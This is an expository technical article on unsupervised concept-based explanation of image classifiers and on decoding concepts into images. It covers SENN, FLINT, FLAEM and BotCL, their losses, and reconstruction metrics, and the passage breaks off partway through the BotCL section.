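# Discovering the Visual Concepts of Image Classifiers Without Labels and Decoding Them into Images

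## What does it mean to find a classifier's visual concepts and decode them into images?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or car models. To do this, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which a person cannot read. Researchers working on concept-based explanation try to restate these numbers as concepts. Each concept is a number computed from the activations that should rise and fall with a single recognisable property of the picture, such as a red eye, a striped wing or a shining headlight. Some methods learn concepts without labels showing which pictures contain them, so nobody knows in advance what each concept stands for. One way to find out is to train a decoder, or use an existing one, which is a network or linear map that turns the concepts back into a picture.

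### One photograph, there and back

In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) trained a concept system on CUB-200, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The steps can be illustrated with that system's dimensions and a photograph from the collection of a Bronzed Cowbird, a bird with a red eye.

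The photograph enters a classifier called ResNet50 at 256 by 256 pixels. The concept system takes the classifier's activations at three depths, a little over 900,000 numbers in total. A small additional network condenses them into 256 concepts, each a three-by-three grid of non-negative values. A pooling step then keeps one number per grid, called the concept activation, which is the value of that concept for this image. Finally, a single layer of weights computes a weighted sum of the 256 concept activations for each species, and the species with the highest sum is the prediction.

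For the Bronzed Cowbird, one heavily weighted concept is "Red-eye", which the researchers named after discovering it. When they multiplied its activation by four, left the other concepts unchanged, and decoded the result into an image, the bird's red eye grew. The decoder in this case is a pretrained image generator that is kept fixed. It also receives supporting numbers that aren't used in the prediction, so not everything in the decoded image comes from the concepts.

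A person has only a few concepts to look at for each species. On average, about six of the 256 are at least half as important as the strongest one. The prediction depends on many more, so a short list of concepts leaves out part of the computation. When Parekh and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts for each image, accuracy on the birds fell from 79.44% to 59.28%.

### The common scheme

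Most of the systems in this field share one skeleton. Write x for the image and f for the original classifier. Then:

- Φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_K(x)) is the concept extractor. It computes K concept activations from the activations of f. The K functions together form the concept dictionary.
- g(x) = Θ(Φ(x)) is the prediction made from the concepts alone, where Θ is a deliberately simple predictor.
- x′ = D(Φ(x)) is the decoded picture, where D is the decoder.

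Because Θ is simple, a concept's importance is easy to state. If Θ is a weighted sum, concept k contributes its activation times its weight for the class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Red-eye" has activation 3 and weight 2 for the cowbird, and a dark-wing concept has activation 1 and weight 0.5. They contribute 6 and 0.5. Dividing by the largest contribution gives relevances of 1 and about 0.08, so an explanation would show the eye and probably leave out the wing.

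Without concept labels, something else has to shape Φ. Parekh and colleagues list three aims that such systems usually build into the training loss.

Output fidelity means that g(x) matches the classifier's own prediction f(x) or, in some systems, the true class. Concepts can meet this requirement without explaining the prediction. With 256 concepts and 200 species, for example, each species could have its own concept, and the concepts would then be the class scores under another name.

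The reconstruction loss penalizes differences between x′ and x during training, so that the concepts carry visible content. But most of a bird photograph is sky, branch and pose, and a dictionary trained only for reconstruction could use up its concepts on those. When Parekh and colleagues removed a term that required the classifier to assign the decoded picture to the same class as the original, the pictures came slightly closer to the originals, but faithfulness fell sharply. Faithfulness is the degree to which the concepts an explanation names affect the prediction. They measured it by deleting the important concepts, decoding again, and recording the median drop in the predicted class's probability, which went from 0.146 to 0.001 when the term was removed.

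Sparsity means that only a few concepts are active for any one image, so a person has little to inspect. Sparsity alone is not enough, because a dictionary that outputs zero for every image is also perfectly sparse.

The aims also conflict. Raising the sparsity weight a hundredfold lowered accuracy on the bird images from 79.44% to 76% and made the decoded pictures noticeably less like the originals. Quadrupling the weight on output fidelity raised accuracy by 0.19 points but also reduced picture quality. The right loss weights therefore depend on what the concepts are for, and Parekh and colleagues say they tuned theirs towards good reconstructions.

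### What "unsupervised" leaves out, and what it keeps

An unsupervised concept is learned without labels for which images contain it, but class labels, or the outputs of a classifier trained on them, still guide the training. The choice between the two matters somewhat. On the bird images, matching the classifier's outputs gave 79.44% accuracy and a faithfulness of 0.146, against 78.89% and 0.076 with the true labels. Classifier outputs are also available for any image, including artificial ones that nobody has labelled.

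The supervised alternative is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained a network to predict 112 yes-or-no bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used those predictions to identify the species. Each concept has a name from the start, and a user can correct a wrong one by hand, but people must first label the training data with the concepts. In the survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Hou, Liu and colleagues give the cost of expert labels as the main reason for turning to unsupervised discovery in medicine. They add that the concepts it finds are often abstract and hard to put into words. A decoder should help by showing these concepts as images.

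A model can score a clearly labelled concept from the wrong evidence. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the training labels for bird attributes, which are identical for every photograph of a species, agree with the annotator's judgment of the individual photograph on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. A predictor given only the per-photograph annotations reached 37.5% species accuracy, while widely used bottleneck models report over 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a hard ceiling, but the audit traced much of the gap to species information leaking into the concept scores. Even in models restricted to small image patches, scores for body, wing and tail attributes peaked on the bird's head. Labelled concepts therefore need to be checked against images, as do unlabelled ones, which have no name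 until someone looks at them.

### Three distinctions that are easy to blur

Concept-based methods are usually called post-hoc if they search a finished classifier's activations for concepts without changing the classifier, and ante-hoc if they make the prediction itself depend on concepts (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). The cowbird system falls between the two. Its original classifier f is frozen, but the concepts are fed into a new predictor g, so the explanation is strictly of g. Although f and g have similar accuracy (80.56% and 79.44%), they may still disagree on individual images or make the same prediction for different reasons.

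Decoders also differ in what they rebuild. Some produce pixels. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), for instance, each concept has a vector, the model multiplies that vector by its estimate of how far the concept is present, and a network turns the products into an image. A concept with an estimate of zero adds nothing to the image. Other decoders rebuild only activations. ICE, a method Kůr and colleagues work through, stores each concept as a direction in activation space and rebuilds the activations at every image position as a weighted sum of those directions. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a large dictionary with few active entries. The decoder in *DisParQ* (2026) takes the concept assigned to each image position and a code for its appearance, and predicts a frozen vision model's summary vector. It receives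 information about the image only through the concepts.

Decoding to activations has a mathematical advantage. Split the classifier into an early part, which produces the activations, and a late part, which turns them into a prediction. Kůr and colleagues prove that

fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where the fidelity error is the typical gap between the original prediction and the one made from the rebuilt activations, and L limits how steeply the late part can respond to a change in its input. If the rebuilt activations are close enough, the prediction has to be close too. For a decoder that rebuilds pixels, the same argument would need a limit on the steepness of the whole classifier, and for a deep network that limit is usually too loose to promise anything. A picture that looks right can still get a different class. The drawback of activations is plain enough: a person cannot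 look at them.

Finally, a system can have a decoder without showing its output to anyone. According to Parekh and colleagues, earlier unsupervised systems used the decoder only during training, to force visual content into the concepts. To show a concept to a person, SENN, an early self-explaining network, picked out the training photographs that activated it most, and its successor FLINT optimised an artificial image until the concept responded strongly. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, instead use the decoder's output as the explanation. They decode a classifier layer into a picture and set it beside the output of an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and rebuild images. If a detail appears in the autoencoder's picture but not in the classifier's, the layer has probably discarded it. Any decoder blurs and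 invents a little, so without this comparison a viewer cannot tell whether the decoder or the classifier lost a detail. The decoder's inventions matter much more when its pictures are the explanation than when it is only a training aid.

### Measuring how close a decoded picture is

Three measures recur in the experiments, and for all three lower is better.

Mean squared error compares two images by averaging the squared differences between their corresponding pixels. It is simple, but it is known to favor blurry images. For example, finely barred plumage might be represented as a row of pixels alternating between black (0) and white (1). If a decoder returns uniform grey (0.5), every pixel is off by 0.5 and the error is 0.25. If it instead returns perfect bars shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel is off by 1 and the error is 1. The grey image has a quarter of the error, though a person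 would say that the shifted bars are nearly right and that the grey image doesn't show the plumage at all.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is an attempt to side with the person. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both images through a trained network and compare the activations. At each layer l and position p they scale the activation vectors y and y′ to unit length, weight the channels by w, and add up the squared differences:

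d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖²

where Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer. They tested the idea on a set of 484,000 human judgments, most of which asked which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Distances from three standard classification networks, before any tuning on those judgments, matched people's choices 67 to 69% of the time, and pixel distance 63.2%. People themselves were only 73.9% consistent, so the networks closed roughly half of the gap. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, which favours texture and local detail over whether the whole thing is the right bird. And since LPIPS is built from a trained network's activations, it can inherit that network's blind spots.

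FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images, never two single images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, run every image through a network called Inception and summarise each collection by the mean m and covariance C of the resulting activations. The distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In their tests it rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or pictures from a foreign collection to a set of faces. What it cannot detect is a mix-up. Take a thousand bird photographs and hand each one back as the "reconstruction" of another. The two collections hold the same pictures, so FID is zero, while almost every pair is far apart by mean squared error and by LPIPS.

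Parekh and colleagues saw a milder form of this. When they cut the bird dictionary from 256 concepts to 64, FID improved from 15.85 to 6.3, but LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.624. As a set, the decoded images looked more like real bird photographs, but they resembled their inputs less.

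## How do the earliest systems learn concepts with an ordinary decoder?

The oldest of these systems is the self-explaining neural network (SENN). *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) builds it up from linear regression, which predicts by summing inputs multiplied by fixed weights. People can follow such a sum because the inputs are measured quantities, each weight has a sign and a size, and the contributions add up. Two later systems, FLINT and FLAEM, kept the sum but changed where the concepts and weights come from. All three train an ordinary decoder, which starts from scratch and rebuilds pixels.

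### SENN: a sum whose weights change with the image

SENN departs from linear regression in two ways. A network called the concept encoder replaces the raw inputs with K concepts, and another network sets the weights afresh for every image. The score for a class is

g(x) = θ₁(x)φ₁(x) + … + θ_K(x)φ_K(x)

where φₖ(x) is the activation of concept k, and θₖ(x), the relevance weight, is how much that concept counts towards the class in this particular image. The K pairs of activation and weight are the explanation. Unlike the cowbird system, SENN has no separate classifier to explain. The sum is the classifier, and the concept encoder works directly from the pixels.

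If the weights can vary freely from image to image, the explanation can be empty. Every concept could have an activation of 1 for every image, and the network that sets the weights could still produce the right scores by acting as a full deep classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They want the weights to stay nearly constant across images with similar concepts, so that θₖ(x) measures how much the score would change if concept k changed a little.

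Their stability loss enforces this with the Jacobian of the concepts, J(x), a table with one row per concept and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one concept's activation changes as one pixel brightens. With five concepts and a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the table has 5 × 784 = 3,920 entries for each image, and computing it during training is slow.

If the weights really were constants, a pixel could affect the score only by way of the concepts, and the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels would equal θ(x)ᵀJ(x). The loss penalises any departure from that:

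L_θ = ‖∇ₓg(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where ∇ₓg(x) is the list of the score's actual slopes, one per pixel value. The product rule shows what is left after the subtraction. The slope of each product θₖφₖ has a part that comes from the concept changing and a part that comes from the weight changing. The concept parts add up to θ(x)ᵀJ(x) and cancel, so

L_θ = ‖φ₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + φ_K(x)∇θ_K(x)‖

and the loss measures how much of the score's response comes from moving weights.

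A one-pixel image illustrates the effect of the stability loss. Let the pixel have brightness x and let the class score be x². The score can be written as a concept φ = x with weight θ = x. At x = 3 the explanation gives a weight of 3, but the score is rising at a rate of 6 per unit of the concept, so the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. The score can also be written as a concept φ = x² with a constant weight of 1. The predictions are the same, but the weight is now correct and the penalty is 0. The stability loss has moved the nonlinearity from the weight to the concept. It does not make the concept easier to recognise, which is left to the rest of the training.

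The full loss is

L = L_y(g(x), y) + λL_θ + ξL_h(x, x′)

L_y is the classification loss, which compares the prediction with the true class y. L_h is the reconstruction loss. λ and ξ set the strength of the two penalties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also want each image to need only a few, non-overlapping concepts. They say they use sparsity for this, but the formula has no separate sparsity term. Their appendix calls ξ the sparsity strength and sets it to 0.00002. If the same ξ multiplied the reconstruction loss, as in the formula, the decoder may have had little influence on the learned concepts.

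They tested learned concepts on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability loss and 98.7% with the strongest stability setting they tried, so making the weights stable reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, deer and trucks, SENN reached 78.56%, which they describe as on par for regularised models of that size. Their other experiments used tables of data, including criminal-risk records, and used the raw columns instead of learned concepts.

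For one MNIST concept, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display training images that share diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens. For another, they display stylised twos. The CIFAR-10 concepts follow dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes and vertical lines. These concepts were enough to diagnose at least one mistake, in which SENN labelled a deer as a ship. Judging by the explanation, a blue background had counted against "deer". This also indicates that the concepts were coarse, since a blue background barely describes either a ship or a deer.

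SENN's main selling point was the stability of its explanations. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a digit, the predicted probability moved by no more than 0.0001, yet the explanations from several post-hoc methods changed visibly. They then searched near each input for the neighbour that changed the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts (or in the raw inputs, for methods without concepts). SENN did substantially better than every other method on this measure, but it was also the only one trained to do well on it.

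It is less clear how much the concepts contribute to SENN's predictions. For CIFAR-10, the concept encoder has just two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, while the network that sets the weights has five much wider ones. Most of the model's capacity is therefore in the weight network, which a person doesn't get to see. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) trained SENN with its official code and default settings, then shuffled each image's activations among the concepts, so that the stripes concept might receive the value that belonged to the blue-background concept. A model that depends on which concepts are present should fail badly. SENN lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 17.5 on CIFAR-10, while their own system, FLINT, lost 87.6 and 74.4. The test was run by developers of a competing system,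 and a stronger stability loss might have changed the result, but the figures suggest that SENN's weights contained most of the information about the class.

### FLINT: fixed weights and a separate interpreter

FLINT stands for "Framework to Learn with INTerpretation", and its three designers later worked on the cowbird system. They treat prediction and explanation as two jobs for two models. The classifier f is an ordinary deep network, free to compute however it likes. The interpreter g takes activations from selected hidden layers of f, turns them into concepts, and predicts the class from those:

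Φ(x) = Ψ(f_I(x)),  g(x) = softmax(WᵀΦ(x))

Here f_I(x) is the activations of the chosen layers, and Ψ is a small network of about three layers whose K outputs are never negative. W contains one weight for each pair of concept and class, and softmax turns the class scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. After training, the weights in W are the same for every image, so a concept can affect g's prediction only through its activation. This is why shuffling the activations was so damaging.

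Parekh and colleagues used LeNet, a small early image network, for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. For CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of the QuickDraw sketches, they used the much deeper ResNet18. The dictionaries had between 24 and 36 concepts. With ResNet18, the classifier has about 11 million adjustable numbers. The interpreter, which produces the explanation, has 530,000, and the decoder has 4.9 million, over nine times as many as the interpreter.

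Training minimises the usual classification loss for f plus three penalties, with β, γ and δ setting their strengths:

L = L_pred + βL_of + γL_if + δL_cd

The output fidelity loss, L_of = −Σ g(x)ᵀ log f(x), summed over the training images, is low when g and f give high probability to the same class. Because the two models are trained together, minimizing this loss can move f's predictions towards g's as well as g's towards f's.

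The reconstruction loss, L_if = Σ ‖D(Φ(x)) − x‖², is the squared pixel difference between the image and the decoder's output.

The last penalty controls how many concepts are active. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of values is spread. To compute the entropy H of a list of concept activations, apply softmax to obtain shares p₁, …, p_K and take −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Then, with Φ̄ as the average of the concept activations over a batch of images,

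L_cd = −H(Φ̄) + Σ H(Φ(x)) + η Σ ‖Φ(x)‖₁

where ‖Φ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the activations for one image and η sets the strength of that term. Some invented activations for a dictionary of four concepts show why it takes three terms:

| Activations for one image | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0015 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39 |

Requiring low entropy for each image favours one strong concept over four weak ones, and an all-zero dictionary gets the worst possible entropy. But a dictionary that used the same concept for every image would also score well, so the −H(Φ̄) term rewards an even spread across the batch. If four images each activate a different concept at 5, the batch average is 1.25 for all four concepts and its entropy is the maximum, 1.39. The table also shows that doubling the strong activation lowers the entropy further without changing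 which concept is active, so the sum of activations is included to stop the values from growing indefinitely.

Parekh and colleagues found that switching on all the penalties at once often ruined training. They trained for two passes through the data on classification and reconstruction alone, then added output fidelity in the third pass and the entropy terms in the fourth.

FLINT's concepts sometimes effectively became class scores, a problem mentioned in the previous section. When Ψ took its input from the last block of ResNet18, exactly one concept was active for each image, and each concept belonged to a single class. Setting β too high had the same effect. The remedies were to use earlier layers or to give more weight to reconstruction, but earlier layers make it harder for g to match f. On QuickDraw, f and g agreed on 78.0% of sketches when Ψ used the ninth convolutional layer, 85.6%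 with the thirteenth and 96.0% with the sixteenth.

### How accurate the interpreter was

The main results are averages over four training runs, all in percent:

| Dataset | Classifier trained alone | FLINT's classifier f | FLINT's interpreter g | SENN | Agreement of g with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
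| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 93.2 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 90.8 |

Training with an interpreter attached did not measurably harm the classifier. The last column matters more for the explanations. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of f and g differ by only half a percentage point, yet the two disagree on nearly 7% of the images. For those images, g's concepts lead to a class that f didn't choose.

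Disagreement between the interpreter g and the classifier f grew with the number of classes. Parekh and colleagues also trained FLINT on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, using dictionaries of 72 and 180 concepts respectively. The classifier kept its accuracy (71.0% on the birds, against 71.3% without FLINT), but g's first choice matched f's on only 85.2% of CIFAR-100 images and 80.0% of bird photographs. The researchers argue that an explanation can still help if f's class is among g's leading candidates. On the birds, it was in g's top five 96.7% of the time. Their argument is reasonable for species that look nearly identical.

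A larger dictionary raised agreement, more on QuickDraw than on MNIST. With four concepts, agreement was 87.4% on MNIST but 19.5% on QuickDraw, though both have ten classes. With eight, it was 97.5% and 57.6%. The four MNIST concepts were also hard to understand, because each had to respond to patterns from several digits.

FLINT can also explain an already trained classifier. In that case the classifier is frozen, the classification loss is removed, and training updates only the interpreter and the decoder. Agreement stayed close to that of the jointly trained version on three datasets but fell from 93.2% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10. Letting the classifier adapt to its interpreter therefore helps somewhat, but most of the agreement doesn't depend on it. The cowbird system uses this frozen setup.

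### Working out which concepts mattered

The relevance scores in the cowbird example follow FLINT's definition. If ŷ is the predicted class and wₖ is the weight of concept k for that class, the concept contributes αₖ = φₖ(x)wₖ to the logit, and its relevance is

rₖ = αₖ / maxⱼ |αⱼ|

where |αⱼ| is the size of a contribution without its sign. Take three concepts whose activations, after pooling, are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and whose weights for the predicted class are 0.9, 1.2 and −0.6:

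| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the logit | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.33 |

Concept B has the largest weight but is barely active, so it contributes a third as much as A. Concept C is evidence against the class and exactly cancels B, leaving a logit of 1.8. FLINT explains a single image by listing the concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it would list A and B but omit C, so a reader would not learn that part of the image counted against the prediction. However, when Parekh and colleagues count the concepts involved in an explanation, they ignore the sign of the relevance, so they would count all three.

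Dividing by the largest contribution can also give A a relevance of 1 when it has no effect on the prediction. If A had a weight of 0.9 for every class, it would add 1.8 to every logit, and the prediction would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The formula measures how much A contributes to a class's score, which does not always explain why that class scored higher than the others.

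Averaging a concept's relevance over all the images that g and f assign to a class gives an overview of the whole model. On CIFAR-10, only 32 of the 360 pairings of concept and class had an average relevance above 0.2. For a single image, about 2.6 of the 36 concepts passed that threshold on average. That's few enough for a person to go through one at a time, if they can see what each concept responds to.

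### Activation maximisation

Parekh and colleagues start with the same display as SENN. For each important pairing of concept and class, they pick the three training images of the class that activate the concept most. On FashionMNIST, the images for one concept showed sandals with heels. A person can't tell from three sandals whether the concept responds to the heel, the strap or the shape of the whole shoe.

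To narrow it down, they use activation maximisation, which searches for an image that makes a chosen concept respond as strongly as possible. The trained network stays fixed. The pixels are what changes: at each step, the procedure works out which small adjustment to every pixel would raise the concept's activation and applies it. Left to itself, this tends to produce noise, so FLINT's version maximises

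λ_φ φₖ(x) − λ_tv TV(x) − λ_bo Bo(x)

TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckle. Bo(x) penalises values outside the normal brightness range. The three λs set the balance between the terms. The search starts from one of the selected training images, dimmed to 30% of its brightness (40% for CIFAR-10), and runs for 300 steps. The pattern is already weakly present in this image, and the search strengthens it where it is.

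For the sandals, the strengthened part was a thin diagonal heel with empty space around it. A CIFAR-10 concept whose top images were white dogs centred on the eyes and nose. A QuickDraw concept that mattered for both dogs and lions picked out similar curved strokes, which formed the ears and mouth of the dogs and the mane of the lions. In all three cases, the researchers learned something from the optimised images that they had not learned from the training images alone.

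These displays also give the best evidence of what FLINT's decoder contributes. When Parekh and colleagues retrained the system without the reconstruction loss, the explanations remained short, but for most concepts neither the training images nor the optimised ones showed a consistent pattern. With the loss, only a few concepts had this problem. They acknowledge that they judged this by eye and that reconstruction doesn't guarantee a meaningful concept.

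### FLAEM: the same parts with fewer constraints

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, wanted something that could be attached to any standard classifier at low cost. Their system, FLAEM after the initials of the title, has the simplest design of the three. The classifier is a ResNet18. Its final features also go to a concept encoder, which is a single layer of weights that outputs K numbers. Another single layer predicts the class from those numbers, and a decoder built from deconvolution layers, which enlarge a small grid of values step by step into a picture, rebuilds the image. With s(Φ(x)) for the prediction made from the concepts, the loss is

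L = L_C(f(x), y) + αL_R(x, x′) + βL_F(f(x), s(Φ(x)))

L_C trains the classifier on the true labels. L_R is the reconstruction loss, again a squared difference, and L_F is the output fidelity loss. After training, the decoder can be thrown away.

FLAEM's loss has two optional terms. If the data include concept labels, one term pulls each concept towards its label. If they don't, FLAEM can rotate each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and learn to predict the angle from the concepts, in the hope that the concepts will then reflect the structure of the objects. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts only slightly, from 90.86% to 90.93%, and the classifier's own accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

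FLAEM has no counterpart to SENN's stability loss or FLINT's entropy terms, so if its concept encoder is purely linear, its basic loss does not favor readable concepts over mixtures of them. Suppose one concept tracks stripes, another tracks wheels, and the two are replaced with their sum and their difference. The decoder and the layer that predicts the class can both recover the originals with simple arithmetic, so the reconstruction and the prediction are exactly as good as before. Reconstruction can make the concepts preserve the image's information collectively, but another constraint is needed to give each concept its own meaning. FLINT's entropy term is one such constraint, because it favors the original pair over the mixed one. An image with stripes at 5 and no wheels has activations of 5 and 0 in the original pair but 5 and 5 in the mixed pair, which raises the entropy from 0.04 to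 0.69.

Sarkar and colleagues tested FLAEM without concept labels on four collections. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they describe theirs as the first system of this type with results at that scale. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. All figures below except the number of concepts are in percent:

| Dataset | Concepts | SENN | FLAEM's classifier | FLAEM, from concepts alone | Agreement |
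|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.50 | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 58.55 | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 76.41 | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 |
| CUB-200 | 312 | 58.81 | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 |

Sarkar and colleagues compare SENN's accuracy with that of FLAEM's classifier, which doesn't use the concepts to make its predictions. SENN always predicts from its concepts, so the fair comparison is with FLAEM's accuracy from concepts alone. FLAEM is still more accurate on all four datasets. Its lead on ImageNet is small, and the size depends on which of the paper's tables one uses. Another table gives FLAEM's accuracy from concepts alone as 58.73%, only 0.18 points above SENN's.

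Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. SENN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 78.56% in the original paper, 77.8% in FLINT's and 84.50% in FLAEM's, where it runs on a ResNet18. The bird results also differ because the papers use different versions of CUB-200. Sarkar and colleagues describe theirs as having 6,033 photographs, about half as many as the one used for FLINT.

They also deleted concepts to see whether the predictions depended on them. For each test image, they rescaled the activations to between 0 and 1, set every concept above a threshold to zero, and predicted the class from what was left. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.19% for FLAEM and 66.57% for SENN. On ImageNet, it fell to 34.52% for FLAEM and 43.91% for SENN. FLAEM's predictions appear to rely more on their strongest concepts than SENN's do, in line with FLINT's shuffling test. But a fixed threshold can remove more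 concepts from one system than from another, so some of the difference may come from the number deleted.

A decoder makes training slower. In the conference version of the paper, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022) report that one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 6.9 seconds for their system, FLAEM, and 4.2 for a concept bottleneck model, which has no decoder. To see what the decoder contributes, they retrained FLAEM on CIFAR-10 without it. Accuracy rose slightly, but the images that most activated each concept no longer had anything obvious in common. FLINT's test gave the same result. In both cases, the researchers judged images from their own system by eye.

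With the decoder in place, the CIFAR-10 concepts looked consistent, but mainly because each one matched a class, such as cats or frogs. There were ten concepts for ten classes, which is close to the outcome that FLINT's designers treated as a failure. With 15 concepts, horses, trucks and cars each took up two. The ImageNet results looked better. One of the 100 concepts learned for its 1,000 classes responded to the faces of tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this sharing to the greater overlap between ImageNet's classes. The shortage of concepts probably helped too, since there were too few for every class to have its own.

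### A decoder that hardly anyone looks at

Like SENN, FLAEM shows each concept through the training images that activate it most. So all three systems train a network to turn concept activations into pictures, but then explain the concepts with other pictures. Parekh and colleagues criticised this practice, including its use in their own FLINT, in their 2024 paper on the cowbird system.

Neither substitute is fully satisfactory. Top-activating images are real photographs, but they include everything else in the scene and show only the upper end of a concept's range. For example, Sarkar and colleagues report that none of the ten concepts in FLAEM's CIFAR-10 model captured deer. Deer make up a tenth of the test images, so a system that missed all of them could score at most 90%, but this one scored 90.86% from its concepts alone. The activations must therefore have contained some information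 about deer, perhaps as a pattern of middling values, that the top-activating images did not show.

Optimised images isolate the pattern better, but they don't look like photographs. This is tolerable for small sketches and clothing pictures. With larger photographs, the procedure tends to fill the image with repeated fragments. Parekh and colleagues show a bird concept for "yellow-coloured head" that is hard to identify from FLINT's optimised image.

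Their claim that the earlier systems made no use of the decoder for display is slightly too strong. In the supplement to the FLINT paper, Parekh and colleagues tried it as a secondary tool on QuickDraw. They decoded a sketch from its full set of concept activations, set one concept's activation to zero, decoded again and compared the two pictures. Two concepts had looked almost identical under activation maximisation, both responding to the faces and ears of cats. In the decoded pictures, one seemed to account mostly for the left ear and the other for the right.

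They warned that the comparison isn't always informative, because several concepts can share the same information. A third concept raised a different difficulty. It responded mainly to blotchy textures, but when they removed it, the decoded picture changed in a way that suggested it also responded to heads on the right-hand side of the sketch. The decoder evidently used that concept to place the head, whether or not the head's position affected the predicted class.

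## Why does reconstructing pixels from concepts get harder on larger datasets?

SENN, FLINT and FLAEM all learned some recognisable concepts from small pictures, but the results were weaker on larger datasets. A dataset can be larger in three ways. Its images can have more pixels. An MNIST digit consists of 784 brightness values, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. It can have more classes, such as 200 bird species instead of ten digits. Its scenes can also vary more. MNIST digits are all pale strokes in the middle of a dark square, whereas a bird may face left or right, close up or far away, in front of leaves, water or sky. Bird photographs differ from digits in all three ways, so a decoder that fails on birds could be failing for any of these reasons.

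Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, because they trained their model, BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner), both with a reconstruction loss and with a substitute for it. They took the idea of learning concepts by reconstruction from SENN and found that it failed on photographs.

### BotCL: concepts that are present or absent

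BotCL predicts the class from K concept activations, each of which should be close to 1 if the concept is present and close to 0 if it is absent. Unlike SENN, it has no second network that adjusts the weights for each image, so the prediction can use only the information in the activations.

For a photograph, a ResNet first divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and represents each position with 128 numbers. BotCL adds a code for each position so that later steps can use a feature's location. Each concept has a learned vector called a prototype. BotCL compares the prototype with every position and converts each result into an attention value between 0 and 1. This is a form of slot attention, in which each of a fixed number of learned vectors picks out its own regions of an image. On MNIST, the concepts also compete for each position, so two of them rarely pick out the same piece of stroke.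 They don't compete on photographs, because a colour, a texture and a shape can all occupy the same place.

The concept activation then reduces the 49 attention values to one number:

φₖ(x) = tanh(aₖ₁ + … + aₖ₄₉)

where aₖₘ is the attention of concept k at position m, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. If the attention is 0.9 and 0.8 at two positions and 0 elsewhere, the activation is tanh(1.7) = 0.94. A third position at 0.9 raises it only to 0.99. The activation therefore records that the concept is somewhere in the picture, with a slight trace of how much area it covers and no direct record of where it is. A single layer of weights turns the K activations into class scores.

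The training loss has five parts:

L = L_cls + λ_R L_R + λ_con L_con + λ_dis L_dis + λ_qua L_qua

L_cls is the usual classification loss. L_con is low when a concept picks out similar features in different images, and L_dis is low when different concepts pick out different features. L_qua pushes the activations towards 0 or 1. The remaining part, L_R, has two versions.

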